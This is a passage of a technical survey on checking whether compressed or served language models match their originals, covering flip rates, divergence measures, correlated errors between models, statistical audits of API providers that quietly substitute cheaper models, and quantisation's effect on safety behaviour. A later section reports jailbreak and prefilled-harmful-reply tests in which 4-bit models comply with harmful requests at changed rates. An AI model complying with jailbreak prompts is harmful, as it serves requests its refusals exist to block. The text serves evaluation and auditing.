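Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a wrong answer can change and still be wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, here the difference between the probabilities of the two most probable options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 on correct answers and 0.43 on wrong ones, so compression changed wrong answers more easily. The 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. The original was right on 63% of questions, so correct answers turned wrong on about 3.2% of all questions, and wrong answers changed on about 4.9%.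 Half of the changed wrong answers became correct, so the net loss was only 0.8 percentage points.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports that as models were compressed to 4 and 3 bits, their question-by-question agreement with the original model deteriorated before their accuracy fell much.

Compression reports often give a distance between the models' probabilities instead of a flip rate. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) tested which distance best predicts changed choices by comparing 19 language models with 802 compressed or perturbed copies. It ran each pair on the same text and counted how often their most likely next token, a word or part of a word, differed. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, came close to this flip rate. The median ratio of flip rate to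 total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.04 therefore suggests that about 4% of token choices changed.

The more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence grows with the square of a small change, and its relation to flips depends on the model and the text. Almeida Felicio compared pairs of compressed models from different settings whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL divergence ranked 11% of these pairs in the wrong order, and total variation 1%. However, a changed token may alter the final answer completely or not at all, so neither measure gives the rate of changed answers.

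Some flips come from restarting the serving software rather than from compression. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) ran two decision models on the same inputs before and after a restart. In the 4-bit versions, a restart changed up to 20 decisions in one model and 22 in the other, while quantisation changed 139 and 136. In the 16-bit versions, a restart changed no decisions in the first model and four in the second. Anyone measuring flips should therefore compare each version with itself first, and avoid changing the serving software and the number of bits at the same time.

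### Searching for disagreements

Random sampling rarely finds uncommon disagreements, so engineers also search for them. Differential testing gives the same inputs to several programs that should behave alike and looks for differences in their outputs, so nobody needs to know the right answers. DeepXplore applied this method to neural networks in 2017. It changed ordinary inputs step by step until one network gave a different answer from the others, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier tests had left inactive.

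Such a search can follow the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each input value would affect the scores. Let a be the class that f chooses at the starting point and b another class. An obvious quantity to increase is the difference between the two networks' leads for a over b:

```
d(x) = (fₐ(x) − f_b(x)) − (gₐ(x) − g_b(x))
```

The search repeatedly moves x a small step in the direction that raises d and returns it to the permitted set X if it leaves. This works well for finding violations of ε-equivalence, because a large d means that some score differs by at least d/2. It can fail for top-1 equivalence, even in a case as simple as the loan example. The approval leads there are 20(x − 0.50) and 20(x − 0.53), so d is 0.6 everywhere, and the search never moves x because the gradient of d is zero.

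A better target is the smaller of two leads:

```
m(x) = min( fₐ(x) − f_b(x),  g_b(x) − gₐ(x) )
```

With two classes, m is positive exactly when f chooses a and g chooses b. Starting from x = 0.60, f's lead for approval is 2 and g's lead for rejection is −1.4. The search raises the smaller lead by lowering x, and finds a disagreement as soon as x falls below 0.53. It ends at 0.515, where both leads are 0.3.

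Gradients are less useful for quantised networks because rounding leaves the output constant under most tiny changes. DFLARE, the tool in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021), mutates images instead. It favours mutations that increase the difference between the original and compressed models' outputs or produce new outputs.

*DiffGAN* (2024) generates tests that help engineers choose between image classifiers. It also lists other uses for differential testing, such as detecting whether a supposedly new model is a modified copy. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) counts both the disagreements it finds and the distinct pairs of conflicting labels. The second count is useful because a thousand images on which one network outputs 4 and the other 9 may all reveal the same weakness.

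Top-1 equivalence on X fails if the classifiers disagree on even one input in X. A search that finds thousands of disagreements still does not refute a bound on the disagreement rate, because the search does not sample inputs from D and the ones it finds may almost never occur in use.

A gradient-based search that finds no disagreement between two classifiers does not prove that they always agree. Suppose g equals f except for an extra term in one score, 5·ReLU(1 − 10,000·|x − 0.3|), for x between 0 and 1. The networks differ only within 0.0001 of 0.3. Everywhere else, both their difference and its gradient are zero, so a search that starts there does not move. With 1,000 starting points drawn uniformly at random, the search would miss the interval 82% of the time. Because the starting points are a random sample, they still support a binomial bound on the disagreement rate under the distribution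 they were drawn from. The later steps of the search do not tighten that bound.

### When models share errors

Differential testing also misses every input on which all the models make the same mistake. This is a general objection to treating agreement as evidence of correctness.

The objection does not affect the use of agreement to check a replacement g for a classifier f. If f is wrong on a share e of inputs and g disagrees with f on a share of at most δ, then g is wrong on a share of at most e + δ. Measuring e still requires labels.

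Agreement between separately built models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same errors. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on questions with four options. If their errors are independent and evenly spread over the wrong options, about 0.4% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Now suppose they are both wrong on 6% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those. They are then both right on 86% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on 3.6%, so about 4% of their shared answers are wrong, ten times as many as with independent errors.

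The 60% assumption is realistic. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

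Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. When models graded other models' answers, all nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, the smaller model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

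Adding models helps less when their errors are correlated. If n models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates reduces random error only as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models would. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates, so 30 such models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading judge models from different companies on one benchmark. The correlation between those judges and open-weight ones was only 0.07, so a mixed panel may provide more independent evidence, although its weaker members also make more errors.

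A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody can tell which one without knowing the answer.

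Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* fitted a standard statistical model to the pairwise correlations of its 15 language models. The fit predicted far fewer joint failures than the 3.3% observed.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) is more optimistic. It reports correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between five models' results on 500 calculation problems, and concludes that the models' failures overlap only partly and that combining the models could help. These correlations are no lower than those in the studies that warn against relying on agreement, so the disagreement is mostly about interpretation. Combining models whose results have a correlation of 0.5 can still help, but far less than if their failures were independent.

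Part of the measured correlation may come from label errors rather than shared misconceptions. If the answer key is wrong, models that all give the true answer appear to share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of its items as possible label errors, but removing them changed the average error per item by only about 5%. Some wrong options also attract almost every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating, for each question, how often other models' wrong answers coincide. CAPA assumes that independent errors spread evenly across the wrong options, so a tempting one raises it even for models with nothing else in common. The cause of a shared wrong answer makes little difference to someone who relies on agreement. A labelled sample gives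 a direct estimate of how often two models agree on a wrong answer, and the binomial bound applies to that rate too.

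## Comparing language models whose outputs are random

The agreement rates in the previous section require each model to give one fixed answer to each input. A language model instead computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats. Even identical models therefore often disagree, as the CAPA example showed, and would fail a check for equal outputs. Long answers almost never match. If two runs choose the same next token 90% of the time after the same text, they produce the same 100 tokens about once in 38,000 attempts.

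Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes the random draw, but outputs can still differ in practice. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to commercial services that host open models, and ran the same models on their own machines. Under greedy decoding, the outputs never matched exactly. Two models can also give the same greedy output but assign different probabilities to tokens, which matters to people who sample.

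### Three relations between output distributions

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model writes the answer y to the prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the candidate. Total variation (TV), which the previous section used for single tokens, equals the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It leads to three relations:

```
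next token:      TV(P(· | x, text so far), Q(· | x, text so far)) ≤ ε
whole answer:    TV(P(· | x), Q(· | x)) ≤ ε
judged feature:  |P(φ(y) = 1 | x) − Q(φ(y) = 1 | x)| ≤ ε
```

In the last line, φ(y) is 1 if a judge decides that the answer y has some feature, such as being correct or being a refusal. The judge can be a person, a program or another model. All three distances are zero for identical models, however random their answers are.

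If two models' distributions over whole answers are within ε of each other, so are their distributions over any judged feature of those answers. The converse is false, because two models can each refuse a request 40% of the time in completely different words. One can also compare the feature's average over many prompts, but this relation is weaker, because models with equal refusal rates may refuse different prompts.

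The next-token relation requires both models to use the same tokens. If a distilled student splits text differently from its teacher, one has to compare their whole answers as character strings, or compare a judged feature of those answers.

### How small differences add up

Suppose the total variation distance between two models' next-token distributions is at most δ after every possible text. Then the total variation distance between their distributions over answers of T tokens is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^T. For δ = 0.001 and T = 1,000, this bound is already about 0.63.

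Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is easier to add up. It is the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over answers that the reference model writes, measured in nats. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence between whole answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. An expected 0.001 nats per token over 1,000 tokens gives 1 nat. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on total variation:

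```
TV ≤ √(KL / 2) = √(1 / 2) ≈ 0.71
```

It helps to add the tokens' divergences before converting the sum to total variation. Converting each token's divergence separately gives a total variation of up to 0.022 per token, and these sum to 22, which is meaningless because total variation cannot exceed 1.

The bound of 0.71 is weak. If the reference model refuses a request 10% of the time, the candidate might refuse it up to 81% of the time. At 2,000 tokens the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing that the probability of any behaviour changes by no more than 5 percentage points over 1,000 tokens would require a divergence below 0.000005 nats per token.

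But behaviour can stay the same even when the guarantee is weak. If the candidate differs only in how often it writes "perhaps" instead of "maybe", the divergence can reach 1 nat while the refusal rate stays the same. The whole difference may instead lie in the first token. Suppose this token decides whether the model refuses, the reference refuses half the time, and the models continue identically afterwards. A divergence of 1 nat then allows the candidate's refusal rate to be as low as 3.5%. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, the divergence in both cases is 0.001 nats per token.

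Sampling settings can also distort the measure. Many services sample only from the most probable tokens. If the candidate cannot produce a token that the reference occasionally produces, the KL divergence is infinite, even though the total variation may be tiny.

### Testing whether two samples have the same source

Someone who can only read a model's answers cannot compute any of these distances exactly, but can test whether two collections of answers come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for companies that sell access to open models. The auditor draws prompts from a distribution π and collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. The null hypothesis is

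```
π(x) · P(y | x) = π(x) · Q(y | x)   for every prompt x and answer y
```

The statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures whether answers resemble others from the same source more than they resemble answers from the other source. Let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token. Then

```
MMD = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 · average k between P and Q
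```

For example, suppose each answer is a single token, "yes" or "no", and P outputs "yes" 50% of the time and Q 90% of the time. Two answers from P match with probability 0.50, two from Q with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.50. The MMD is 0.50 + 0.82 − 1.00 = 0.32. To find out whether a measured value could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recomputes the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

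Counting matches by position misses some differences. If P outputs AA or BB with equal probability, and Q outputs AB or BA with equal probability, each position contains A half the time under both models, so the MMD is zero. More general ways of comparing strings would detect this difference, but Gao and colleagues found that these methods needed more samples to detect realistic changes.

In their simulations, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, using 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each, cut off at 50 tokens. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

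In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by one company. The endpoints covered four models and nine companies. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with Meta's published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues disclose that their coauthor Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints passed every test.

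An endpoint that fails the test may be no worse, since on programming problems the MMD between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. A small sample can miss a large difference, so an endpoint that passes may not be equivalent. With enough samples, the test would fail an endpoint even for a difference too small to matter.

A claim that two models are close requires an upper limit on the difference between them. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, treats two models as equivalent on a judged feature only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between their rates lies within ±5 percentage points. In one comparison of a 4-bit model with its original, an automatic judge's labels gave an interval from −3.0 to +3.0, which meets this criterion. A smaller set of human labels gave −9.1 to +10.7,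 which neither establishes equivalence nor shows a difference.

The same method works on other features. *AgentProv* (2026), for example, compares which tool a model calls, and shuffles the endpoint labels separately within each type of request.

### Providers that substitute another model

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If a share ρ of the answers comes from a substitute R, the endpoint's distribution differs from P by ρ(R − P). Total variation is proportional to ρ, but the MMD is a squared distance, so it is proportional to ρ². With 20% of answers substituted, the MMD is 4% as large as with full substitution.

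Cai and colleagues found that when an 8-bit quantised version supplied 20% of the answers, the MMD test rejected no more often than it would by chance. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantised version, far below Gao and colleagues' median. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at telling quantised models from the originals. Benchmarks are not much help either, since the scores are often close. On MMLU, the 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B scored 77.8% and the original 78.2%. Some differences were larger, such as a fall from 20% to 15% on mathematics problems for Llama-3 8B, but a provider can recognise benchmark questions and send them to the original model.

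Honest providers also change the distribution of answers when they choose their own temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), penalise repetition or add instructions to every prompt, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether the answers are consistent with any reasonable way of serving the claimed model.

Mei and colleagues run the claimed model on each answer and measure how surprising the answer's tokens are to it. They subtract the average surprise expected for the model's own text and divide the result by its standard deviation. They then choose the temperature at which these scores average about zero, which compensates for shifts that affect all the answers. Individual answers from a substitute model tend to remain surprising, so the audit counts the answers that score above 3. To set the limit on this count, they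 simulate audits under 16 to 19 honest configurations and use the strictest limit that keeps false alarms below about 5% in all of them.

With 200 requests, the audit by Mei and colleagues raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 endpoints that they classed as honest. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the MMD test and of the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) had no power once Mei and colleagues calibrated them to the same configurations. But their own audit detected even 25% substitution at most 7% of the time when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer, and the answers were long.

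The honest configurations include 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so passing this audit is not evidence that a provider serves the model at full precision. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that reduced precision can be detectable, depending on the model and the prompts.

Audits of real services still find discrepancies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. Their performance differed from the official service's by up to 47%, and 46% of model identity tests failed. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found that six third-party routes to a model differed from the official one on 12 prompts, while the official route passed a comparison with itself. Its results could not show whether the cause was a different model, lower precision or different serving software.

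### A changed model or a noisy computer

The same model can also give different answers on the same service because of rounding. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which the processor adds numbers, which changes how the sums are rounded. Some models also route each token to a few of many subnetworks, and the other requests in the batch can influence the route. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one large model on the same prompt produced 80 different outputs.

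One approach is to average out the noise. Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the single letter "x", request one token and average each log probability over the requests. They compare the averages from two periods, again by shuffling. The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. In tests on altered versions of five models with up to 8 billion parameters, it distinguished changed from unchanged models more reliably than the MMD test. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

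Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on one large marketplace returned log probabilities. Their method also does not distinguish a new model from new hardware, and they do not try to, because either can affect a user's results.

Karvonen and colleagues distinguish rounding differences from a changed model by controlling the randomness. Much of the software that serves language models picks each token by adding a random number, scaled by the temperature, to every token's score and choosing the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same numbers. Suppose the verifier computes scores of 2.00 for token A and 1.90 for token B, and the scaled random numbers are 0.30 and 0.45. The totals are 2.30 and 2.35, so the model should choose B. A rounding difference of 0.01 does not change that choice. If a quantised model scores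 A at 2.10 instead, it chooses A, and the verifier records a gap of 0.05 between its own totals for the expected token and the one it received.

When honest machines shared seeds, more than 98% of their tokens matched, so checking whether outputs are equal almost works again. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares this average with those from several honest combinations of hardware and software. About 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

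Someone still has to decide which variation counts as honest. For one model, switching to different serving software caused deviations about as large as those from this 8-bit storage. Karvonen and colleagues excluded that software from their main set of honest configurations, but note that users may decide differently.

Providers can instead remove the noise by fixing the order of additions, an option that popular serving programs now offer, but this uses the processor less efficiently. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text quickly, recomputing it in a fixed order before releasing it, and going back wherever the two differ. On a fixed setup, an auditor could then check that outputs are equal. If the provider cooperates, secure hardware can also certify which program and weights are running. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests.

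### What changes when benchmark scores do not

Compression can alter safety-relevant behaviour without much effect on capability. Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their compressed 4-bit versions. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. In another test, the models received jailbreak prompts, which try to get around refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them, and its 4-bit version with 34.8%. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

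The 4-bit version of Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the change does not make it safer overall. The size of Qwen's change is uncertain. It was 6.2 points according to the automatic judge and 19.4 according to human labels, but the human estimate has a wide margin of error and Kaya was the only annotator.

Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the weights would have the same effect by shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise of the same size. On average, these controls changed the rates by about one point or less. Subtracting the actual rounding errors instead of adding them moved both estimates in the opposite direction. The effect therefore depends on the particular errors. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not significantly change either model's behaviour.

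Changes in likelihood are a poor indicator of changes in behaviour. With half of the rounding error applied, Llama's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points, although the average log probability of the original model's harmless replies had changed by only 0.005 nats per token. Those replies came from greedy decoding, so this figure does not estimate the KL divergence. The format that reduced likelihood the most left Qwen's behaviour in the first test almost unchanged.

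Responses to individual prompts can also change while the overall refusal rate stays nearly the same. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed only the stored intermediate results. With 4 bits, Mixtral-8x7B refused 38.4% of 320 harmful prompts, compared with 37.5% before. It complied with 19 of the 120 prompts it had previously refused (15.8%) and refused 22 that it had not refused before.

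The paper treats this flip rate as the critical measure of safety, but much of it may be noise. Even 8-bit storage flipped 10% of Mixtral's refusals. In Kaya's first test, 8-bit weights changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing any model's overall rate. Noise cannot explain the change at 2 bits, where Mixtral refused only 6.6% of the prompts.

### Proofs about two transformers

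One can run both models on any prompt and compare their next-token distributions directly, so checking a list of prompts needs no solver. A proof is useful when the set of prompts is too large to list. With Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, for example, there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts.

Theoretical results suggest that transformers are hard to compare. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies simplified transformers in which each attention head looks at a single position and the model accepts or rejects a text of any length. Deciding whether two of them accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it takes memory exponential in the models' size. For ReLU networks, deciding equivalence is only coNP-complete. The paper also cites a proof that verification is undecidable for transformers with ordinary softmax attention if their numerical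 precision has no fixed limit. These results do not rule out proofs for particular models or for short texts, but the paper describes transformers as "largely out of reach" of practical verification.

Current tools mostly verify a single transformer. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tighten the linear bounds used to prove robustness properties of sentiment classifiers. These bounds are loose because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and loose bounds cause false alarms. Comparing two transformers would add the approximation errors of the second model. The two-network comparisons at VNN-COMP 2026 used ACAS Xu networks with about 13,000 parameters each, while even Kaya's small chat models have more than 200,000 times as many.

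Proofs are possible for large language models when the two versions share their weights. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether two programs implement the same model by using algebraic rules to rewrite one program's graph of operations into the other's. For example, multiplying by each half of a matrix and joining the results is the same as multiplying by the whole matrix, whatever numbers the matrix contains. This does not require analysing individual neurons, so it can scale to models far larger than the solvers described earlier can handle. A related tool, TrainVerify, formally verifies programs that split the training of a language model across many processors. These methods can catch mistakes in converting or distributing a model, but they cannot bound the effect of quantising or fine-tuning it, because both change the weights.
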